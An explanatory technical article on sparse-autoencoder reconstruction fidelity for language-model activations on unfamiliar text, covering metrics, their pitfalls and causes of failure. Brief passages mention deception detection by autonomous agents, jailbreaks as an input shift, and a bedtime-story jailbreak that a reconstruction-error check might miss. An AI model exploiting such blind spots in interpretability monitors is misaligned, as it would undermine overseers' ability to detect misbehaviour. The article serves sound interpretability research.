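# Sparse autoencoder reconstruction quality on out-of-distribution inputs

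## What does a sparse autoencoder reconstruct, and when is an input out of distribution for it?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that approximates a language model's internal state as a sum of a few learned components. Many of the components respond to something a person can name, such as food, so researchers use sparse autoencoders for interpretability, the effort to work out how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers fit the components to the internal states that one body of text produces, then apply them to the text they want to study, which may be quite different.

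That gap matters for some of the uses people most want. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 language models. The hoped-for applications they list include detecting hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents. A model may well misbehave on kinds of text missing from the autoencoder's training data.

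### From text to activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It processes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a vector of numbers, called an activation. Because the layers mix in information from earlier tokens, the activation for "bank" differs between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. Researchers can read activations at several points within a layer. A common choice is the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

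Reading an activation number by number reveals little. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, took apart, a single unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, which works as long as only a few concepts are present at once. If so, a short weighted sum of directions should come close to any activation $x$:

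$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ belongs to one feature, $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this token (usually zero), and $b$ is a constant offset. The set of $M$ directions is the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues built dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions for vectors of 512 numbers and trained them on 8 billion activations.

### Encoding, decoding and training

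A sparse autoencoder finds the strengths and rebuilds the vector in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder multiplies the surviving strengths by their directions and adds them up:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

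The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. For example, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the 2,048 numbers of an activation in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, from 128 active features out of 32,768.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to make a loss small on average over the training activations. In the general form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set out, the loss has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term, sometimes with an auxiliary term as well:

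$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

$S$ grows with the number or strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. There is a trade-off between the two terms, since more active features allow a closer fit. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without the sparsity term, the network could reproduce its input without separating anything meaningful.

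Versions of the autoencoder differ mainly in $\sigma$, the rule for which features fire. The original version uses ReLU, which keeps every positive value and zeroes the rest, with the sum of the strengths (the L1 norm) as the penalty. Because this penalty grows with strength, the strengths come out too low and the reconstruction suffers. Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced ReLU with JumpReLU, which zeroes values below a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature and leaves values above it unchanged. Their penalty is the number of active features, regardless of strength. This number does not change smoothly as a threshold moves, so they estimate its slope from the activations close to the threshold.

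Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the others to zero. This lets them train on squared error alone, without a sparsity penalty. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average number of features per token, so one token can use more features than another.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, the number of active features can vary from one text to the next, but plain TopK fixes it at $k$, so any difficulty with an unfamiliar input has to appear as reconstruction error instead. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models settle on an output language, uses JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma and TopK dictionaries for Qwen and Llama. In such a comparison, only the Gemma dictionaries could show more features firing on foreign text.

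Whatever the rule, the dictionary's directions, encoder weights and thresholds stay fixed after training. Each new activation passes through them once, and the encoder does not search for the best available combination of directions.

### Measures of fidelity

The most direct measure is the squared error of the reconstruction, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. By itself it is hard to interpret, because activations differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers and between models. Researchers therefore compare it with a crude baseline, the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$. Summed over tokens $j$, this gives the explained variance:

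$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores an explained variance (EV) of 1, a dictionary that does no better than the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Many papers report $1 - \text{EV}$ instead, calling it the "fraction of variance unexplained". Ognev and colleagues compute the mean $\bar{x}$ from the evaluation text, whereas *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) computes it from the training activations. This choice matters when the evaluation and training texts differ. For training, Ognev and colleagues also use a normalised error that divides each token's squared error by $\lVert x_j \rVert^2$ without subtracting the mean, so it is not interchangeable with $1 - \text{EV}$.

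Delisle and Tan found a more serious weakness. In many models a few enormous values, which they call massive activations, put most of the variance along a single direction. Let $w$ be that direction's share of the variance. The unexplained fraction then splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Dictionaries reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first part vanishes and the second shrinks by the factor $1-w$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, where $w$ is about 0.999, their dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence of fidelity unless one knows how the variance is spread across directions. Ognev and colleagues chose layers without such outliers, so their scores avoid this problem.

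Sparsity has a simpler measure. L0 is the average number of active features per token:

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The remaining measures concern what the model does with the reconstruction. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, let the later layers run as usual and look at the predictions. The standard yardstick is next-token cross-entropy (CE), the average of the negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss increase is the difference the replacement makes:

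$$\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}$$

Lieberum and colleagues use it as their primary measure of fidelity. Others prefer a share, the loss recovered, which sets the loss increase against the damage from deleting the activations altogether ("ablating" them):

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{abl}} - \text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

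There are two common ways to delete the activations when measuring how much of the loss a dictionary recovers. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark suite, set them to zero, while Ognev and colleagues substitute the mean activation. This choice can change the score even when the reconstruction is the same. Suppose the untouched model has a loss of 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. If zeroing the activations gives a loss of 12, the dictionary recovers 98%. If substituting the mean gives a loss of 4, it recovers 90%.

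Gao and colleagues showed that the zero baseline can make reconstructions look better than they are. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4 by that measure. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

Cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the one token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over possible next tokens, $p_j$ in the untouched model and $q_j$ after the replacement:

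$$\text{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{v} p_j(v) \log \frac{p_j(v)}{q_j(v)}$$

This divergence is zero only when the predictions are identical, whereas the loss increase can be zero or negative even when the predictions change substantially. SAEBench also has a normalised version of the divergence, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) writes as one minus the ratio of the divergence to its value under zero ablation.

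These measures can disagree. Ognev and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each of four small models. The explained variance was almost the same for Llama-3.2 (0.807) and OLMo-2 (0.812), but the share of loss left unrecovered was 6.3% in Llama-3.2 and 2.9% in OLMo-2. Gemma-3 had the highest explained variance (0.868) but a larger KL divergence than Qwen3 (0.246 against 0.186). Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar mismatch within single models. The fraction of variance left unexplained was roughly comparable across the places in the model where they read activations, but the loss increase was consistently higher in the residual stream. They conjecture that even a small error there affects everything downstream.

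On unfamiliar text, squared error and explained variance can show that the reconstruction has moved further from the activation, and L0 can show that more features fire, which by itself is neither good nor bad. Neither result establishes whether the reconstruction has lost information needed for a particular task. For next-token prediction, the loss increase and the KL divergence measure the effect of any lost information. For a classification task, a direct test is to train simple classifiers on the original activations and again on the reconstructions, then compare their accuracy, as Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) did in *FaithfulSAE* for tasks such as sentiment and news topic. Features can still be meaningless when every fidelity measure is good. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its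 own feature, without teaching a researcher anything.

### Two training sets and a test input

An input can be out of distribution relative to either of two bodies of text. The first, usually vast, is the text that developers used to train the language model. The second is the dictionary training corpus, which researchers ran through the trained model to produce the activations used to train the sparse autoencoder. Unless otherwise stated, an out-of-distribution input below is of a kind that is absent or rare in the dictionary training corpus.

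*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two kinds of distribution shift in machine learning. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, and semantic shift is a change in how labels depend on the inputs. A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so covariate shift is the kind that affects its reconstructions.

This scheme treats the dictionary training corpus separately because a dictionary can learn a feature only from activations that contain it. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) quantify this in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. If a feature occurs with probability $p$ per activation, and the activations are independent, a training set of $U$ distinct activations misses it entirely with probability $(1-p)^U$. With 40 million activations, a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens has about a 2% chance of being absent, and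 one that occurs once in a billion has about a 96% chance. Training for longer on the same activations does not help. Real activations are correlated, so Koriagin and colleagues offer the formula as a motivation rather than a guarantee.

Most published scores come from the easiest case, in which the test input resembles the training data of both the language model and the autoencoder. Lieberum and colleagues trained their autoencoders on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Gemma 1, the predecessor of the models they studied, and by default evaluated them on that distribution too. Koriagin and colleagues tested on a million tokens of held-out web text. Using held-out text guards against memorisation, but it doesn't test the autoencoder on a new kind of text.

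A language that the model knows can be missing from the corpus used to train the dictionary. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) trained one set of dictionaries on English Wikipedia and another on multilingual Wikipedia for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using the same architecture and the same number of tokens (2.1 billion). German text is out of distribution only for the English dictionaries, although the language models can read and write German. Ognev and colleagues, who used an English corpus, state that behaviour in other languages is untested.

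Text can also be in a dictionary's training corpus but unfamiliar to the model. Cho and colleagues trained dictionaries for the Pythia models, which had received no instruction tuning, on collections of instructions paired with responses. They call such text out of distribution because they use the model's own training text as the reference, so their definition differs from the one used here. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, 29% of features recurred when they retrained the dictionary from a different random start on text the model had generated, compared with 13% on the instruction collection FLAN. In all five models where they compared the two, dictionaries trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, were slightly to clearly more consistent than those trained on self-generated text.

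Some inputs are out of distribution for both the language model and the autoencoder. One example is a page in which a faulty scanner has swapped every third letter for a digit, assuming that this pattern of errors occurs in neither training set. Random sequences of tokens are a more extreme example, and Cho and colleagues used them as a test, counting the features that fire on more than a tenth of this random input. A poor reconstruction of either input would be harder to interpret than a poor reconstruction of German, because the model itself may have formed no stable representation for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

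### Unusual text and unusual activations

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from one layer, one token at a time, rather than text. Let $g_\ell(t)$ be the activations that text $t$ produces at layer $\ell$. The relevant distribution for reconstruction is that of $g_\ell(t)$ when $t$ comes from the autoencoder's training corpus. A text that could never occur in that corpus may still produce activations in a high-density region of this distribution.

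A translated sentence can be only partly out of distribution for a sparse autoencoder. *Multilingual Steering by Design* cites earlier work in which multilingual models learned representations that several languages share, and its own analysis found a common component across language families alongside signals specific to each language. To the extent that a German sentence and its English translation share directions at some layer, a dictionary trained on English text already has those directions, but it may lack those that mark the sentence as German. The mix of shared and language-specific directions changes with depth, so the same sentence can be further out of distribution at one layer than at another.

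Ordinary inputs can also produce extreme activations. Many models place a special marker at the start of every text, and its activation is often unlike any other. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first position cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. Lieberum and colleagues dropped start, end and padding markers from both training and evaluation. So when the model processes a plain English sentence with its usual start marker, the first activation is of a kind their dictionaries were not trained on.

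A model can do something surprising even when every activation is of a familiar kind. For example, a request for dangerous instructions in the form of a bedtime story might activate features for narrative, affection and chemistry. Each is common in web text, and the autoencoder could reconstruct them all well. The unusual part is what the sequence leads the model to do, and the autoencoder does not process the sequence as a whole. A low reconstruction error would therefore not guarantee that the model is behaving normally. Nor would a high error imply danger, since it could come from a page of badly scanned text.

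How often text, activations and behaviour diverge in this way is an empirical question, and three kinds of shift are of particular interest. The first is a shift in format or style, such as to fiction, code, misspelled text, long documents, or the markup that separates the turns of a chat. The second is a change of language, where the model may be fluent in the new language but the dictionary's training corpus is almost entirely English. The third is adversarial prompts, especially jailbreaks, which are written to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks range from fluent role-play to strings of seemingly random characters, so there is no reason to expect the same result for all of them.

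## Can fidelity scores from different kinds of text be compared?

Researchers estimate how much fidelity a dictionary loses on fiction, German or jailbreaks by comparing its score on that text with its score on text similar to its training data. But most of these scores are ratios, and changing the text changes the denominator as well as the error. A score can therefore fall even if the reconstructions do no more damage than before, or stay level while the damage grows.

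### One loss increase, several scores

Suppose a researcher tests the same dictionary on English and on a language that the model predicts poorly. The losses below are invented, and the scores are calculated from them.

| | English | Poorly predicted language |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the untouched model | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Loss with reconstructions | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Loss with activations set to zero | 12.0 | 12.0 |
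| Loss increase | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss recovered | 95% | 91.7% |
| Loss increase relative to the untouched model | 25% | 8.3% |

The reconstructions add 0.5 to the loss in both languages, yet the share recovered differs:

$$\frac{12.0-2.5}{12.0-2.0} = 95\%, \qquad \frac{12.0-6.5}{12.0-6.0} \approx 91.7\%$$

In the second language, the untouched model's loss is already half the ablated loss, so the same increase of 0.5 is a larger share of the gap between them. The dictionary would have to keep the increase down to 0.3 to reach 95% there. The example uses the same ablated loss for both languages because a model with its activations ablated may do little better than guess at random, and a uniform guess over about 163,000 tokens has a loss of 12 in any language. In practice, the ablated loss can also vary with the text.

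Dividing by the untouched model's loss instead reverses the ranking, so English looks worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, bases its score on this ratio and warns that differences in baseline loss can distort comparisons between models. They can also distort comparisons between texts. The normalised KL divergence has a similar weakness because its denominator is the divergence that zero ablation causes. If the untouched model predicts little better than chance, zeroing the activations changes its predictions less, and the denominator shrinks.

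The plain loss increase has no such denominator, but it is an average per token. If the tokenizer splits a non-English sentence into twice as many tokens as its English translation, the same increase per token is twice the increase per sentence. An increase of 0.5 also means something different for a model that predicts well than for one that predicts badly.

### What a high share can hide

A reconstruction that recovers 95% of the loss can still increase the loss by 0.5, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 39% on (geometric) average. The share looks high because the baseline is very poor, since zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed.

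Gao and colleagues propose a different unit, training compute. Within a family of models, loss falls fairly predictably as training compute grows, so one can take the model's loss with reconstructions in place, find how much compute would train a model to that loss, and report this as a share of the original compute. Their figure of a tenth for GPT-4 comes from this conversion.

If the curve has the common form $L(C) = E + aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute and $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, the remaining share is

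$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - E}{L_{\text{clean}} - E}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

If, purely for illustration, $E = 1.0$ and $\alpha = 0.15$ in both languages of the example, the English increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is equivalent to cutting compute to about 7% of its original amount, while the increase from 6.0 to 6.5 is equivalent to cutting it to about 53%. The same increase in loss corresponds to a larger cut in compute near the floor $E$ because each further reduction in loss there takes far more compute.

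Model size can serve as the unit in the same way. The loss is then expressed as the number of parameters a model trained on the same amount of text would need to reach it. On the Pile, a loss increase of 0.3 is roughly the gap between the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters.

The conversion conveys the damage better than a recovered share does, but it is hard to do for unfamiliar text. It needs a scaling curve for each kind of text, and the loss in a rare language depends on how much of that language the training data contained as well as on total compute. The result is also sensitive to the assumed floor, $E$. Raising $E$ from 1.0 to 1.5 in the English example cuts the remaining share from 7% to 1%.

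The conversion to equivalent compute may also measure the wrong thing. Someone who uses a dictionary only to flag requests about weapons does not need it to preserve the model's knowledge of football, so a large drop in equivalent compute may be tolerable. But users can't tell from a low score which knowledge is missing, and on unfamiliar text it could be the part they need.

### Explained variance and the variety of the text

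Explained variance measures reconstruction error relative to the spread of the activations around their mean. Activations from a corpus that mixes code, news and dialogue will tend to be more spread out than those from a corpus of only rental contracts. If the dictionary's errors have the same average size on both, the mixed corpus gets the higher score because the errors are a smaller fraction of its spread. The lower score on the contracts would then reflect how similar the contracts are to one another, even though the dictionary reconstructed their activations just as accurately on average.

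Pooling different kinds of text can also raise the score, because the variance of a combined test set includes the distance between the groups as well as the spread within each. A dictionary can therefore explain a larger share of the variance on English and German together than on either alone.

Papers also define the denominator differently. *Llama Scope* (2024), which introduced a large set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, divides the squared error by the squared length of the activation without subtracting the mean. Suppose the average squared error is 10, the variance is 50 and the squared length of the mean activation is 150. The score is 0.80 if the mean is subtracted (centred) and 0.95 if it is not (uncentred). A dictionary that always returned the mean would score 0 by the centred formula and 0.75 by the uncentred one. Changing the text changes both the mean and the variance, so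 the gap between the two scores may change too.

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* shows how misleading explained variance can be when its denominator is large. Its measurements compare two models rather than two kinds of text, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper tests TopK dictionaries with eight active features, trained on middle layers of Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Explained variance was higher in the larger model (0.961 versus 0.807), but inserting the reconstructions also raised the loss more in that model (76.5% versus 66%).

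The squared error per token was 3.7 times as large in the bigger model (161 against 44), but the variance of its activations was about 18 times as large (4,131 against 227), so the unexplained fraction was smaller. The length of the error relative to the length of the activation, which does not depend on the variance, was 0.58 in the bigger model and 0.51 in the smaller one.

A second reason for the mismatch is that the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small error $\delta = \hat{x} - x$, the change in loss is approximately

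$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g^{\top}\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. Explained variance rewards a dictionary for capturing directions along which activations vary a lot. If the loss depends strongly on a direction with little variance, a dictionary can miss it at almost no cost to its score.

These measurements are poor evidence that larger models are harder to reconstruct. The 95% confidence intervals for the loss increases overlap widely (53% to 83% for the smaller model, 62% to 95% for the larger), and each dictionary came from a single training run on only 10 million tokens. When the author trained dictionaries with 32 active features on 100 million tokens, the increases fell to 10% in the smaller model and 8% in the larger, reversing their order. Even so, a dictionary can explain 96% of the variance and still leave the model with a much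 higher loss.

Extending the training of the smaller model's eight-feature dictionary from 10 to 50 million tokens raised explained variance only from 0.807 to 0.863, but halved the loss increase from 66% to 33%. On another kind of text, a difference of a few points in explained variance could likewise accompany either a small or a large change in the model's predictions.

### Errors of equal size

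Two errors of the same length can do different amounts of damage, depending on their direction. In 2024, Wes Gurnee used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to test whether sparse autoencoder errors are unusually damaging for their size. Lee and Heimersheim later repeated the test with other baselines in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024).

Gurnee ran 2 million tokens through the model in sequences of 128. For each activation $x$ with a reconstruction at distance $\varepsilon$, Gurnee drew a random vector at the same distance:

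$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \varepsilon u, \qquad \lVert u \rVert = 1$$

Gurnee then replaced a layer's activations with either the reconstructions or these random vectors, and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. In the residual stream, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer, and about 2 to 4 times as large a loss increase. For dictionaries trained on the output of attention layers, they caused 0.9 to 1.7 times as much divergence.

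The reconstructions were shorter than the originals, but this does not explain the gap, because shortening the original activations to match left the predictions almost unchanged. The gap also did not come only from errors building up over many tokens, because it stayed above twofold at the affected token when Gurnee replaced a single activation. Reconstructions ranged from no worse than a typical random vector to far worse. A token's rarity did not predict the size of the gap, which is some evidence against the idea that these dictionaries fail mainly on rare words.

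Gurnee also raised the possibility that the random baseline was too easy. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the directions that hardly vary may have little effect on later layers. A random error spreads over all directions, so much of it could be harmless. Reconstruction errors could do more damage simply because they lie along the directions that the model uses.

Lee and Heimersheim tested this by making the random errors more realistic. They generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the error. In another version, they used the difference between two real activations. They confirmed Gurnee's gap against fully random directions, but it mostly disappeared against either realistic baseline. The divergences were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied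 considerably between layers, and they could not explain why.

Other work on these errors fits the milder interpretation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations step by step towards a target and recorded where the output changed most sharply. The sharpest change came at about step 41 for both real targets and their reconstructions, but at about step 52 for random targets. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error in Gemma 2 9B into a linear function of the activation and a remainder. Each part increased the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

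On ordinary text, the errors seem to do about as much damage as expected from errors in directions that activations normally take. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law linking squared error to both the loss increase and the KL divergence when they varied only dictionary size. The law broke down in some cases, such as when they changed the number of active features after training. A change of text could also break it if the new errors fall in directions to which the model is more or less sensitive. Running Lee and Heimersheim's baseline separately on each kind of text would help distinguish errors that are larger from errors that are more damaging for their size.

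A dictionary's training method can also lead it to score well on one measure and badly on another. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end dictionaries, which are trained to preserve the model's output, generally have a large squared error but a low KL divergence. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a new kind of dictionary had nearly twice the normalised error of a TopK dictionary (0.24 against 0.13) and more than four times the KL divergence. Yet the model predicted the next token slightly better with the new dictionary's reconstructions than with the original activations. The paper attributes this to the reconstructions dropping parts of the activation that do not help prediction. By that account, the dictionary improves the model's predictions, which is not the same as reproducing what the model does.

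### What a fair comparison needs

The cleanest comparison changes only the text and keeps the model, layer and dictionary the same. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* notes that squared error depends heavily on layer and model size, but within one layer it has the same units for every text. A study can report it directly or divide it by the same variance for every text, such as the variance on the dictionary's training corpus. For the effect on predictions, it is most useful to publish all three losses (with activations untouched, replaced by reconstructions, and ablated) so that readers can calculate whichever ratio they prefer.

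Reconstruction error should always be reported with L0. With a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary, unfamiliar text may activate 120 features per token where familiar text activates 60. If the error is the same on both, the dictionary has used twice as many features to explain the unfamiliar text, so its explanation is less compact, a difference that the error alone does not measure. Comparing dictionaries with different L0 is harder still. Lee and Heimersheim found that the reconstruction errors of sparser conventional dictionaries changed the model's output more, even when the error vectors had equal length.

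To compare fidelity scores across texts, researchers need to treat tokens with extremely long activation vectors the same way in each text. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) reports that fewer than one token in a thousand could dominate the total squared error, and that in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B such tokens accounted for essentially all of it. In Qwen3-8B, the first token of each sample was one of these, and sometimes there was a second, usually a digit in the Pile but an early content word in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A difference in scores between those two corpora could therefore come from a few tokens that have no bearing on the rest of the text.

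Cagnetta and Acevedo dropped the start-of-text marker and then every token whose activation had a squared length more than 20 times the layer's median. This removed less than 1% of tokens in each of five models and changed explained variance by less than 0.03 in all but Qwen3-8B. Without these tokens, scores on the Pile and WikiText were nearly the same.

The same tokens can also make a dictionary look better than it is. For Qwen Scope, a published set of dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the overall unexplained fraction. After they removed the activations with extreme lengths, about 0.8% of the total, the two fractions were almost equal. The developers of Qwen Scope excluded such activations from training but did not publish their cutoff, so outside researchers cannot reproduce the filter exactly.

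Text length affects the scores because a model usually predicts better with more context, which lowers its untouched loss and changes every ratio calculated from it. The first token also makes up a tenth of a ten-token message but only a thousandth of a thousand-token article. And a dictionary's training data may not have included late positions. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so a long document differs from their dictionaries' training data in length, and possibly in subject too. Karvonen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by fixing the context at 128 tokens and leaving out start, end and padding markers, though only on a single corpus of web text.

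Finally, each kind of text needs its own score and confidence interval. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that averages over all tokens give little weight to rare ones. If code makes up 2% of a test set and initially has the same squared error as the other text, doubling the error on code raises the overall error by only 2%. Small samples of one kind of text also give noisy estimates. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so resampling whole documents or sequences gives a more accurate interval than resampling tokens. The Pythia measurements used 200 sequences, about 51,000 tokens, and the interval for the loss increase in the larger model still ran from 62% to 95%. A test set of that size could easily miss a moderate difference between two languages.

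## Why would a dictionary fail on unfamiliar inputs, and why might it not?

A sparse autoencoder can do badly on unfamiliar text because its dictionary lacks a direction that the new activations contain, or because its encoder picks the wrong features even though the dictionary contains the right ones. A better search at test time could correct a poor choice of features, but only training on suitable text can add a missing direction. Still, both problems may be minor, since new text may mostly combine familiar features in new ways.

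### A direction the dictionary lacks

Suppose an activation consists of 3 units of a direction $u$, for formal prose, and 4 units of a direction $v$, for organic chemistry. The two directions have length one and are at right angles, so

$$x = 3u + 4v, \qquad \lVert x \rVert^2 = 3^2 + 4^2 = 25$$

If the dictionary contains $u$ but nothing with a component along $v$, the best possible reconstruction is $3u$. The error is $4v$, so the reconstruction loses 16/25, or 64%, of the input's squared length.

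A dictionary with many thousands of directions will often contain something closer. Say it has a cooking feature whose direction $w$ has a cosine of 0.6 with $v$ and is also at right angles to $u$. The best strength for $w$ is $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$, which leaves a squared error of

$$\lVert 4v - 2.4w \rVert^2 = 16\,(1 - 0.6^2) = 10.24$$

The loss falls to 10.24/25, or 41%, and one more feature fires. More partial matches would reduce the error further. The table assumes that the substitutes are at right angles to $u$ and to one another.

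| Directions available besides $u$ | Active features | Squared error | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ itself | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| None with a component along $v$ | 1 | 16 | 64% |
| One substitute (cosine 0.6) | 2 | 10.24 | 41% |
| Two substitutes (0.6 each) | 3 | 4.48 | 18% |
| Three substitutes (0.6, 0.6 and about 0.53) | 4 | 0 | 0% |

A direction missing from a dictionary can increase reconstruction error, L0, or both. It can also lower L0, because the missing direction activates no latents if none can substitute for it.

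A large error does not always mean that the reconstruction has lost the information about chemistry. If the dictionary has no substitute for $v$, the reconstruction contains no trace of $v$, so a classifier could not use it to tell how much chemistry the activation contained. With one substitute, $w$, the error is still large, but a classifier could in principle infer the amount of chemistry from the strength of $w$, as long as the text does not also mention cooking. With three substitutes, the reconstruction loses nothing, but a researcher reading the list of active features might see cooking, medicine and heavy industry, and no chemistry.

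The activation function affects which of these outcomes occurs. TopK with $k = 2$ has room for $u$ and one substitute, so the loss stays at 41% however many substitutes the dictionary holds. With $k = 1$, it keeps $u$ (strength 3), drops $w$ (strength 2.4), and loses 64%. In real activations, familiar features usually need all $k$ places, so a substitute can enter only by displacing one of them.

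With ReLU or JumpReLU, any number of substitutes can fire, as long as each passes its threshold. For example, $w$ fires at its full strength of 2.4 if its JumpReLU threshold is 2, but doesn't fire if the threshold is 3. A ReLU encoder with a bias of −1 would reduce $w$'s strength to 1.4, leaving a squared error of 11.24, or 45%.

### An encoder that misfires

These calculations assume that the encoder finds the best strengths for the directions it has, which it may not. Suppose the dictionary contains $v$, but chemistry always had a strength of 8 or more in the training corpus. A threshold of 5 would then not have hurt reconstruction during training. On new text with 4 units of chemistry, the feature does not activate and the reconstruction loses 64%, as it would if the direction were missing.

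Overlapping directions cause another kind of error. Take an activation with 3 units of one known direction and 4 of another, where the two have a cosine of 0.5. An encoder that only measures the activation along each direction gets $3 + 4 \times 0.5 = 5$ and $4 + 3 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, because each measurement includes part of the other direction. The reconstruction is too long, and its squared error is a quarter of the activation's squared length. Training can adjust the encoder's weights to compensate when features often fire together, but it is much less likely to do so for a pair that never fired together in the training corpus.

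One can separate the two causes by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a search. For each activation, the search looks for strengths $h$ that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

FISTA, a standard algorithm for finding a sparse set of feature strengths that reconstructs an activation (leaving out the constant offset), starts with every feature at zero. It repeatedly adjusts all the strengths together to reduce the error, setting small ones to zero. Unlike the encoder, it can switch a feature off once another feature has accounted for the same part of the activation. If FISTA does much better than the encoder, the encoder caused the poor reconstruction.

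Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran this test on artificial activations made by mixing known concepts at random. During training, one concept appeared only alongside half of the others, and the test data paired it with the other half. When FISTA used the true directions, a classifier could tell from its output with about 97% accuracy whether that concept was strong, even when there were 10,000 concepts. When FISTA used the directions a sparse autoencoder had learned, it recovered the concepts hardly better than the autoencoder's own encoder did.

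The learned directions were therefore the main obstacle, even though the paper's introduction attributes earlier failures of sparse autoencoders to their encoders. More training data did not close the gap. But the main results measure how well each method recovers the concepts, not reconstruction error. A dictionary can have the wrong directions and still reconstruct an activation perfectly, as the dictionary with three substitutes does.

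For real activations, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar test on dictionaries from Gemma Scope. The test replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that builds up the set of active features step by step, using the same number of features as the encoder. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5%. Poor feature choices by the encoder therefore seem to be a minor source of error on ordinary text, unless the search makes similar mistakes. The test text came from the Pile, so the result doesn't show how often thresholds misfire on text unlike the training corpus. Running the same search on German or chat text would measure that directly.

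### Old features in new combinations

A dictionary might reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well if they only combine known features in new ways. A dictionary of 32,768 features with 128 active at a time allows more than $10^{360}$ different sets of active features. A corpus of billions of activations can contain only a minute share of them, so most activations in ordinary held-out text are probably new combinations too. Dictionaries reconstruct those fairly well, so jailbreaks or foreign sentences made of known features should be no harder.

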